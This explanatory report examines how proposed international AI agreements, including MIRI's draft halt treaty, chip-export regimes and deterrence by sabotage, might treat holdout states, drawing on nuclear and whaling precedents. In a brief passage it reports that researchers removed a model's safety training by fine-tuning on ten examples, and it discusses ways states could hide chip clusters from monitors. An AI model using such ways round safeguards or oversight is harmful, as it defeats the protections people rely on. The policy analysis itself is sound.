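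Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, which is closer to what an isolated outsider could use. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, slightly less than doubling each year. At that rate, an outsider would need about seven years to close a hundredfold gap. The result may not hold for runs thousands of times larger, and the study did not include training after pretraining.

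### Would a research halt slow outsiders too?

All of these rates reflect a world where the leading companies are doing research as fast as they can. Outsiders benefit from this work by reading published papers, hiring experienced staff and downloading released models. They can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's ability for about 3 percent of its training compute. If the leaders stopped producing new methods and stronger models, outsiders would soon have less to copy.

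Anthropic thinks its methods would help its competitors. METR had unusual access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Outsiders could do their own research, but that takes compute as well. Researchers need to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

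software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, an outsider with as much research labour as the leaders but only a hundredth of their research compute would progress about one-eighth as fast. If the leaders' rate had been threefold a year, the outsider working alone would need roughly 33 years to close a hundredfold gap, instead of 4.2. If it had been sixfold, the outsider would need roughly 20 years instead of 2.6. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from applying one researcher's equation to a situation that has never existed. They are consistent with MIRI's judgement that an outsider with little compute would need many years of research to overcome a coalition's advantage.

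The slowdown would happen only if the halt covered research as well as large training runs. If members limited the size of their models but kept inventing and publishing more efficient methods, they would help outsiders catch up. Even a full halt would not erase existing knowledge. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, which MIRI lists among the main dangers, and outsiders could use existing AI models for some of the research.

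Leaks would matter a great deal, because an outsider that kept up half the former rate of progress would need only twice as long, about five to eight years. Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take decades, so members would probably have to stop such an outsider or persuade it to join long before that work was finished.

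## How do proposed AI agreements treat states that refuse to join?

The strictest proposal would deny holdouts AI chips, forbid members to help their research, and allow members to sabotage or bomb a project aimed at superintelligence. Milder proposals would allow sales of advanced chips only to states that accept safety rules. Another proposal would rely on rival powers' threats to sabotage each other's projects, without a treaty. No government has adopted any of these designs. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, but the passages announcing the talks set no limits on AI development and did not mention other countries.

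### The draft treaty from MIRI

Scher and colleagues drafted their proposed halt as a fifteen-article treaty. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. Article IV bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

Some existing models already exceed the cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a margin for error and for better training methods.

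Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the cap, so breaking it with small hidden clusters would be slow.

Outsiders would lose access to most of this hardware. Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for selling them AI chips and chip-making machines. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips, including some made with technology more than a decade old. An outsider could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centre, though Scher and colleagues note that members could forbid this too.

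Article VIII bars members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and from supplying chips for it. The list is long because a company could split its work between countries, for example by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

Article XII lets members act against any state, whether or not it has joined, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. They should normally start with trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If there is no time for these, or if they fail, a member may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware.

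Under the article, protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a member may not use them as a pretext to take territory or change a government. The member must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the Executive Council reviews each action. But a member can act on its own judgement before that review, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A non-party has made no such promise and could treat a strike as an act of war.

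Article XII is broader than it first appears because Article II requires members to assume that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-party that trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 could therefore face protective actions even if it only wanted to build a better chatbot.

Article XV makes leaving harder than the NPT did for North Korea. A departing member must spend its notice period removing or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention stronger options, such as "killswitches" that could let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips.

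| | NPT | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to non-parties | Allowed if safeguards apply to the nuclear material | Presumption of denial for AI chips and chip-making machines |
| Duty concerning non-parties' programmes | Nuclear-weapon states must not help them | Members must help, or at least not obstruct, efforts to stop them |
| Use of force | No provision | Allowed as a last resort |
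| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | Twelve months |
| Equipment on withdrawal | No duty to give it up | The departing state must remove or disable it |

### Why the draft is stricter than the NPT

In a footnote, Scher and colleagues accept the common view that the NPT kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But they point out that India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without joining, and North Korea got it after leaving. They argue that a single superintelligence built by a non-party would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange "and must be treated accordingly".

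A government with a nuclear bomb still has to decide to use it, and other governments can deter it from doing so. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence could kill everyone without anyone deciding that it should. Members of an agreement could not rely on deterrence, so they would have to stop a holdout's project before it succeeded.

This reasoning holds only if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. If AI is a more ordinary technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the draft would permit military strikes on data centres to prevent harms that societies could manage in other ways.

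The draft is more flexible about whether states join than about how they behave. Taiwan's cooperation is essential because of its chip industry, but its disputed status would make joining difficult. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, so that Taiwan could remain outside the agreement without being a holdout.

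### Could the agreement start without everyone?

By Scher and colleagues' estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably take a couple of years. In a separate essay, MIRI responds to the objection that a partial agreement would therefore be pointless. It concedes that outsiders could do damage in several ways:

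- **Talent flight.** Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of researchers who moved to a non-party could greatly help its programme.
- **Offshored projects.** A member could secretly carry out prohibited research in an unmonitored country. The opportunity to do so would make members trust one another less.
- **Monitoring costs.** Members have to watch outsiders, including those that pose no direct threat. The cost is highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it, and it weighs most on small countries.
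- **Undercutting by firms.** Companies outside the agreement would avoid the cost of complying with it and could charge less. Their competitors would then lobby governments not to join.

MIRI also describes how the agreement could collapse suddenly. If one state rushed to build superintelligence and the others were unsure they could stop it, members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and do the same.

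MIRI thinks a partial agreement can work if it includes the countries that make and own most of the chips. Countries outside the agreement would struggle to replace their chips as they wore out or became obsolete. Members could let new members use their computing clusters, and rich members could share poorer ones' costs. The founders, including the United States and China, would do much of the expensive early monitoring. Members could also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement to protect their own companies from being undercut.

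These incentives would be strongest for countries that have few chips and depend heavily on trade with the United States or China. MIRI's historical examples are less encouraging. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea kept its bombs, and both countries had joined the NPT. India, which never joined, is a closer parallel. The nuclear exporters eventually gave it most of the trade they had withheld.

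### Would AI research move to non-parties?

The nuclear record is somewhat reassuring about the risk that researchers would move to holdout states. The NPT did not drive the most advanced nuclear research to India, Pakistan or Israel. India's and Pakistan's weapons appear roughly comparable to American and Soviet ones of the 1940s and 1950s. Leading research centres are hard to rebuild elsewhere because they need money, skilled workers, dependable laws and the prospect of future profit. Countries that defy international rules often have trouble providing all of these.

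But the NPT gave scientists in the five nuclear-weapon states little reason to move, because it let those states continue weapons research. An AI halt would end frontier research in every member state, so many researchers would have to change fields or move to a state that had not joined. AI work is also easier to do remotely than nuclear weapons work, and a finished model is easy to copy. Even in the nuclear case, the designs A. Q. Khan stole gave Pakistan a large head start.

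Governments might be able to track the people most critical to frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to this work. Article IX would allow officials to interview researchers and monitor where they work. MIRI adds that people who move abroad to do prohibited research should risk arrest.

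MIRI also proposes that the coalition fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for holdouts to hire. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Funding these jobs is likely to meet less resistance than monitoring thousands of people who have broken no law.

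### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) suggests that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of the chip supply to regulate frontier AI rather than stop it. These countries contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. They would agree to regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and restrict non-members' access to advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models to keep them from undermining these rules. O'Keefe compares the arrangement to COCOM, through which Western countries controlled exports to communist states during the Cold War.

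Most states willing to follow the rules could join. Poorer members might receive subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept these benefits and then leave, so members would have to design the benefits to prevent a departing state from keeping chips or models. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the hardware and software.

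In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) modelled a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the NPT's rule for nuclear exports. An international agency would check whether each country enforced safety and security rules on its AI developers. Participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to those that passed. A country that failed could regain access by changing its rules.

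Chip production is so concentrated that Belfield's agreement would need only a few founders: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would want to prevent another country from becoming a "compute haven", where weak rules attract AI developers much as low taxes attract money to a tax haven. A chip embargo could take effect quickly, because new generations of chips soon make older stockpiles uncompetitive.

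O'Keefe and Belfield would both withhold trade from states that refuse to join, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did with India between 1992 and 2008. Neither proposes military action. Withholding trade is a reasonable response if each unregulated developer adds somewhat to the total risk, but it would not satisfy a government that believed one outsider's AI could kill everyone.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could be called unfair for the same reason as the NPT, because it would divide countries into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object if they lost access. Smuggling is another risk, though Belfield judged that it had so far done little to weaken existing American-led export controls.

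China is a greater difficulty for both plans. O'Keefe wrote that if China built an independent chip industry, the coalition would be "seriously weakened" unless it admitted China. Belfield expected the agency to start without China because China and the United States were generally hostile to each other, China objected to the export controls, and Americans feared espionage. The Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way to buy chips that those controls already deny it.

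### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a voluntary halt as unworkable because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage instead. A government would not try to build superintelligence because it would expect a rival to disable the project before it was finished. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack.

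The threats would escalate in steps. Governments would start by spying on a project, then covertly corrupt its training runs, and then openly attack its data centres or power plants with cyberweapons. Physical attacks would come later still, but Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

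This system doesn't require states to join anything, so refusing to join has no consequences. A project becomes a target if a rival fears it. This avoids long negotiations, but each power decides for itself which projects are too dangerous, and a mistake could start a wider conflict. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments explain in advance how they would respond, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities.

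They do not rely on deterrence for terrorist groups or "small pariah states". The major powers would try to keep both from getting any advanced chips. A small holdout would therefore face much the same embargo as under a treaty, but with no defined way to have it lifted.

### What if the holdout has nuclear weapons?

Threats of force are least credible against a nuclear-armed state. To support the protective actions they propose, Scher and colleagues cite sanctions, sabotage and bombing against Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China did not yet have a bomb. No coalition has tried to disarm India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea by force since they acquired nuclear weapons.

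*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two replies to the objection in its title. The first is that no government that understood the danger would build superintelligence. The supplement argues that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons against its enemies.

The second reply is that a leader who does not believe in the danger would still hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia and other powers if they had made clear that they would act in self-defence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if the threat failed, saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated.

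The first reply does not help with the most likely holdout, a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. The second is stronger, but it depends on how certain the coalition seems. A nuclear-armed government might doubt that other countries would risk nuclear war over a disputed prediction about AI. Cyberattacks are less likely than bombing to provoke a war, but they may only delay a determined government.

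### How chip controls weaken

As training methods improve, a fixed cap on training computation allows more capable models, and withholding chips becomes less effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise such limits, after testing how much computation new models need to match the performance of earlier ones.

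Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep blocking the same capabilities, members would have to lower the cap from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^22 within three years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would fall from 16 H100 chips to less than one. Inspectors would then be close to monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

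Their draft bans research partly for this reason. It also lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would be dangerous. Neither measure stops a holdout from doing its own research. Belfield likewise accepts that major efficiency improvements would weaken the case for a chip agreement. MIRI concludes that governments should start soon, because prohibited projects will become harder to stop as chips and methods improve.

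### What have governments agreed so far?

Scher and colleagues' plan cannot begin without the United States and China, and the two governments have only recently resumed talks on AI. They had held no official talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an analysis carried by ChinaTechNews. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. American officials wanted a joint group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, and hoped for at least one round of talks before Xi's visit to the United States in September. After several delays, the two governments instead planned to discuss AI alongside trade and other issues at a pre-summit meeting.

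The visit produced a modest agreement. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That article and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) both reported that the next exchange was due by November.

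The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "AI", uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese announcement still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The quoted passages set no limits on training, chips or research, and they do not mention third countries. But the incident channel resembles an early step in Scher and colleagues' plan. They suggest the United States and China could begin with joint declarations and secure communication between officials, then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full treaty, including its rules for non-parties, would come only after that.

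## Which ways of handling holdouts could work in an AI agreement?

Offering holdouts trade in return for accepting inspections looks like the most useful approach for AI among those tried in the nuclear and whaling regimes. It would work only if inspectors could check all of a holdout's large chip clusters and members could withdraw the trade benefits. Limits on chip sales would give holdouts a reason to accept the offer. Opt-outs and research exemptions are safe only if no single project could cause a catastrophe. Voting rules can protect an agreement, but they can't bring a holdout into it. None of these approaches would allow members to recall a trained model once someone has copied it.

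### What can a nuclear precedent show?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The works cover the early years of a powerful invention, rivalry between states, international agreements, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz found three main uses for the comparison. Some writers borrow concepts from it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. Others draw warnings from it. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so one study in the review warns against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Other writers argue that governments can at least discuss radical ideas, since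 they seriously discussed the Baruch Plan.

Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is used throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that none of the three uses of the comparison requires the technologies to be closely alike. It is useful even to learn that a nuclear rule would fail for AI, and why.

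This is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but not to copy it. A negotiator who wants to know whether a particular rule would work still has to examine the differences one by one. Some works in the review also caution that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check what other choices would have led to.

If a way of handling holdouts failed for the same reason under both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the whaling moratorium, that reason is less likely to be peculiar to nuclear weapons. Exceptions failed in both regimes because the government that wanted one also decided how far it went. India chose which of its reactors to open to inspectors, and Japan decided how many whales its scientists needed. Two cases can't establish a general law, but they are a reason to give that decision to someone else in an AI agreement.

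### Uranium, chips and model weights

An AI agreement would have to deal with both chips and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). Chips are the closer match to uranium, because they are physical and only specialised plants can make the advanced ones. Scher (2025), the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, estimated in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main component of all advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories.

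Chips are harder to find than uranium once they have left the factory, because they aren't radioactive. A large cluster is still conspicuous because it uses so much power. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, according to Scher, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Small clusters are much easier to hide, and buyers do evade controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. At 2025 prices, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

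Model weights have no real nuclear equivalent. A copy of a weights file works as well as the original, and the owner may not know it exists. A country that wants more enriched uranium has to make it or get it from someone who then has less. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes a similar contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and AI models, which spread cheaply once released.

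Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, and is quickly getting cheaper. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years. The developer's safeguards offer little protection once others can retrain the model. In one experiment Gomes describes, researchers undid a model's safety training by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

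Chip controls can stop a holdout from training a new model but not from using one it already has. An agreement would therefore need to start before anyone trained a model too dangerous for a holdout to possess. Similarly, Scher argues that members could safely keep running existing models only if none of them was already dangerous.

### Five devices and their records

The table gives the best historical case for each method and how that method failed. The last column separates published proposals for AI from inferences drawn from the two regimes.

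| Device | Best historical case | How it failed | Basis for applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply limits on non-parties | Canada's threats helped bring Italy and South Korea into the NPT in 1975 | France and China supplied states that other exporters refused | Proposed by Scher and colleagues, O'Keefe and Belfield |
| Trade in return for partial inspection | India's 2008 waiver | India kept its military reactors closed and went on making bomb material | O'Keefe and Belfield propose trade for full compliance; the lessons about partial inspection are inferences |
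| Opt-outs | Norway objected and stayed in the IWC | Norway sets its own limit | Inference from whaling |
| Research exemptions | Japan's permits kept it in the IWC for three decades | Japan licensed itself | Inference from whaling |
| Supermajority rules | The moratorium survived its opponents' majority of one in 2006 | The same rule blocked new whale sanctuaries | Inference from whaling |

### Supply limits and trade

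Supply limits only affect what a state can buy in the future. Canada cut off nuclear trade with India after the 1974 test, but it could not take back the reactor that had made the plutonium. Chips would pose the same problem, because a government that planned to refuse an AI agreement would have a strong reason to stockpile them while others negotiated. Exporters would therefore need to restrict sales before the agreement took effect.

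Gomes argues that restrictions can make AI harder to supervise if they leave people without a lawful alternative, because buyers turn to smugglers, to foreign cloud companies with weaker rules, or to downloaded models that they run unobserved. Gomes prefers to let models circulate widely and build safeguards into the chips that run them. If governments do restrict access, Gomes expects that subsidised, monitored cloud computing would let them observe more of the activity. The smuggling case supports part of this argument, since it shows that demand can move to where governments cannot observe it. But it does not establish how much more computing power the buyers would have had without the controls.

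Companies could also take advantage of a holdout's weak rules. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, worries that a company might do work in one country that is illegal elsewhere and then profit from it everywhere. Weapons treaties mostly apply to governments, so Pearce looks to the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes individuals, for ideas, but concedes that states are unlikely to give such a court power over AI developers. Members could still close their markets to companies that trained forbidden models abroad, though they would first have to identify those companies.

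India's bargain is a poor model for deciding what to inspect. Inspectors could put a power reactor under safeguards and check that its uranium stayed there, but a chip cluster can analyse hospital scans one week and train a banned model the next. If an AI agreement exempted some large clusters from inspection, as India's exempted eight power reactors, the state could use those clusters for whatever the agreement prohibited.

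India's waiver also left each exporter to decide whether to stop trading if India tested a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement could avoid this if members rented out computing power instead of selling chips and agreed in advance on what would end a rental. Without that agreement, one friendly supplier could keep the rental going. Members can end a rental at once, but they can't easily recover chips they have sold if a state takes the benefits and leaves, a danger O'Keefe raised.

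### Opt-outs and research exemptions

Norway's objection let it stay in the IWC with no outside limit on its catch. An AI agreement could give objectors a substitute limit. A state that rejected a cap of 10^24 operations on training runs might accept one of 10^25 and agree to the same inspections as everyone else. The other members would then know more about its training runs than if it left.

If AI does harm gradually, an opt-out clause like the whaling convention's could work, because a few states with looser limits would be tolerable, as Norway's minke hunt has been. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, the clause might permit the project that the agreement was meant to prevent. It would also be unsafe to let the United States or China opt out, since if one objected, the other probably would too.

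Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" proposal, which Hatz describes, shares some of these features. It would allow advanced AI to spread to a limited extent, under common norms for its use, and would share the benefits more widely. It might reduce the number of holdouts by admitting some states that would otherwise refuse to join. But like the NPT, it would risk dividing the world into states with the technology and states without it.

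A research exemption is harder to leave out, because someone has to work out how to make advanced AI safe, and that may require training advanced models. But while research whaling produced data and meat, which did not make later hunts more powerful, a training run for safety research leaves behind a capable model that someone could copy or misuse.

Japan's permits suggest several precautions. An outside body, not the government that wants the exemption, would have to approve each project before it began. The approval would limit the size and number of training runs, and the resulting models would stay in a monitored facility. Reviewing projects afterwards would be too late. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's second Antarctic programme in 2014, nine years after it began, and an AI project would finish much sooner than that. Scher and colleagues already propose advance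 approval for medium-sized training runs.

### Voting rules

The IWC's three-quarters rule made the votes Japan recruited much less useful, because a narrow majority could not lift the ban. The rule suited a catch limit of zero, which stays at zero if members do nothing. A fixed cap on training computation becomes less strict over time, because better methods get more out of the same computation. Under a three-quarters rule, just over a quarter of the members could in effect loosen the cap by blocking every update.

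One remedy would be to lower the cap automatically each year unless three-quarters of the members voted to stop the reduction. Anyone buying votes would then need a large majority to weaken the agreement. However, states outvoted on an increasingly strict cap might leave, as Japan left the IWC.

Scher and colleagues would instead let a small number of states change the rules, so that the agreement could respond quickly, and would give the United States and China a veto. Buying small states' votes would then achieve little. But either of the two powers could block an update, and other members would have less say over rules that bound them.

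### A state with 10,000 chips

Suppose a mid-sized state refuses to join an agreement that caps training runs at 10^24 operations. It has 10,000 H100 chips in one data centre, which would have cost about $310 million in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips would take about two years to reach the cap. If the state's chips worked together equally efficiently, they would reach it in little more than a day and perform 10^26 operations in about four months. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth as many.

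The state might lack the methods, data and experienced staff to build a frontier model. But it would have enough chips to worry the members, and an embargo would reduce its stock only slowly. If a fifth of the chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have about 3,300 after five years, which could perform 10^26 operations in about a year.

| Device | Offer to the state | What other parties would learn | What inspectors could see |
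|---|---|---|---|
| Supply limits | No new chips until it joins | Refusing has a price, but chips bought beforehand are safe | Power use, heat and some purchase records, all from outside |
| Trade bargain | Rented computing power and help with AI services, if it opens its data centre | Refusing can pay, unless members get terms at least as good | Activity on the chips at the sites it opens |
| Opt-out | Membership with a higher cap, such as 10^25 | The cap is negotiable | As much as in any other member, if the opt-out covers only the cap |
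| Research exemption | Approval for particular safety projects | Calling a project "safety research" may get it past the cap | The size of each run and its stated purpose, but not everything the staff learn |
| Supermajority rule | A vote, and protection against sudden changes | Recruiting a few small states will not loosen the rules | Nothing more than before |

If the state refused every offer, members could still monitor some of its AI computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Infrared sensors can detect an undeclared data centre by its heat, and electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. If a cloud company from a member state ran the site, the company's billing records would reveal more. But members couldn't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, from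 electricity use alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

Inspectors would see much more with the state's consent. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the declared computations to check the results, or limit the connections between groups of chips so that they can't easily train one large model together. Scher describes research on both methods as early-stage.

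Meters built into the chips would be better still, but they are years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years for the new chips to become widespread. Chip-making may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than that. Ansari argues that the meters need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. IAEA inspections rely on the same principle.

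Partial inspection would slow the state without stopping it. Suppose the state opened a site with 9,000 chips to inspectors and kept 1,000 elsewhere. The hidden chips could still reach the cap in about 12 days, but they would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. Members who feared only the largest training runs might accept that delay for a while, but those who thought 10^24 operations was already dangerous would gain almost nothing.

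The strongest offer to a holdout is probably rented computing power in return for inspection of all its large clusters, with an embargo if it refuses. Members could publish the same terms for all non-parties before any state asked for an exception. This would avoid part of the problem with India's waiver, which rewarded one holdout with terms that others could not get. Inspectors at the data centre still could not tell whether the state had sent a copy of a finished model abroad.

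### Should members wait for every state?

A recent attempt to regulate autonomous weapons shows what can happen when negotiators need everyone's consent. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of arms, met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules for weapons that can find and attack targets without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported.

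The convention works by consensus, so the supporters had to keep weakening their text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of talks. A proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

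The parties agreed on 21 November to draw up an instrument by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes in a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International that states that want such rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

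A different voting rule might have changed the outcome. If all of the roughly 100 supporters were parties, they made up more than three-quarters of the membership, enough to pass a rule under the whaling convention's procedure. The objectors could then have exempted themselves, as Norway did from the whaling moratorium, and the treaty would not have bound several of the main arms producers. It might still have done some good, because each army that gives up a weapon reduces that weapon's use.

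Which states join an AI agreement first matters more than how many, because 100 members without frontier AI would add much less than the few states that have it. Gomes cites figures from Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. An agreement could therefore take effect once states with, say, 90 percent of the world's AI computing power had joined, however few they were. This condition is an inference from those figures. Small holdouts could not block such an agreement, but either the United States or China could.

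Both regimes also began without universal support. The NPT took effect without France, China and India, and the whaling moratorium passed although seven governments voted against it. But the two superpowers had already agreed on the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study included in Hatz's review, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.
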